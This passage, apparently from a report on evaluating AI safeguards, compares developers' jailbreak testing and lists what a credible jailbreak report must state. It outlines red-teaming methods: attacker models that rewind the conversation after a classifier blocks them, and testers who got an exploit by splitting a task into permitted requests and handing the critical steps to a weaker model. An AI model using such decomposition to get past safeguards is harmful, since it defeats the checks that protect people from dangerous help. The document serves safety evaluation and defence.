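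### What developers publish

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI lists human red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks as possible evidence, and wants outsiders to gather or review some of it. The principles don't cover safeguards against model theft, so a developer must argue separately that attackers won't get the weights.

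Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes how to build such an argument, but it dates from April 2025, so it can't show which attacks Google ran on Gemini 4. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more recent accounts of their testing. The Anthropic column below covers the robustness tests in the company's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, which predates Fable 5.2 by two months.

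| Type of test | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets | Harmful requests and known prompt injections | Offline tests, and jailbreaks from earlier rounds |
| Automated attacks | A language model that can rewind the conversation, and Shade | OpenAI's latest internal attackers |
| Outside testers | Two contracted companies, with the number of prompts each sent | External jailbreak testing |
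| Gradient attacks on the developer's own model | None among the robustness tests | None named |

OpenAI's phrase "automated red-teaming" could cover both gradient searches and prompts written by another model, so it's unclear whether the attackers used Astra's weights. White-box attacks show little about what a chat user can do, so it's fair to give them less space. But they would help in assessing the values claim and the risk of theft, and for a closed model, only the developer can run them or give someone else the access to do so.

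Anthropic's card gives enough detail to judge some of its results. In one test, a language model without safety training attacked Fable 5.1, with 400 calls for each task. The attacking model learned when a classifier had blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. An automated check confirmed whether the attack had achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. This check avoids the errors of a judge that rates how harmful a reply sounds.

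One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. If attackers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, 74 hours without one only rules out a rate above roughly one per 25 hours. This is weak evidence that the model would resist expert attackers, given that AISI has needed only a few hours to break some other systems. The contractor sent over 6,500 requests, but they weren't all independent attempts, because many belonged to the same lines of attack.

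In four sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit by splitting the task into permitted requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but a control in which the testers used only weaker models would be better evidence.

Anthropic also tests the model without its production classifiers, and these tests are more relevant to the values claim. On plain harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without developer instructions and 99.53% of the time with the instructions it receives on Claude.ai. The weights were the same in both cases. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies that refused the request but then gave details meant to reduce harm.

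In another post about Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure measures the model's refusals, so it is more informative about the model than a system's overall block rate would be. It still can't show whether Astra recognises harm better or has learned more about the jailbreaks OpenAI uses. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more readily for accounts it considers high-risk, so a result may depend on the kind of account the tester used.

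### What a report must state

A jailbreak result can carry weight in a safety case only if the report states:

- **The claim:** which of the three claims the result is meant to support, for what harm, and what result would count against it.
- **The system:** the model version, the developer's instructions, the type of account, and which classifiers were on. If a blocked request goes to another model, the report should give separate results for that model.
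- **The attackers:** whether they used gradients, another search, a second model or their own writing, and what they knew about the defence. The report should say whether they could adapt to this system or only reused attacks made for another.
- **The effort:** attempts, turns, hours and cost, including the work of everyone who found nothing.
- **The grouping:** how many people, scenarios and separate lines of attack the attempts came from, with success rates per attempt and per scenario.
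- **The judge:** what counted as success, and the judge's error rates on each kind of attack.
- **The controls:** how the same attack did on a model known to be vulnerable, and how much a weaker model or one without safety training could do with the same prompts.
- **The cost to ordinary users:** how often the system refused harmless requests during the same period.
- **The repairs:** what the developer changed after the test, and whether anyone then tried new attacks as well as the old ones.
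- **The expiry:** which changes to the model, its safeguards or publicly known attacks would require a new test.
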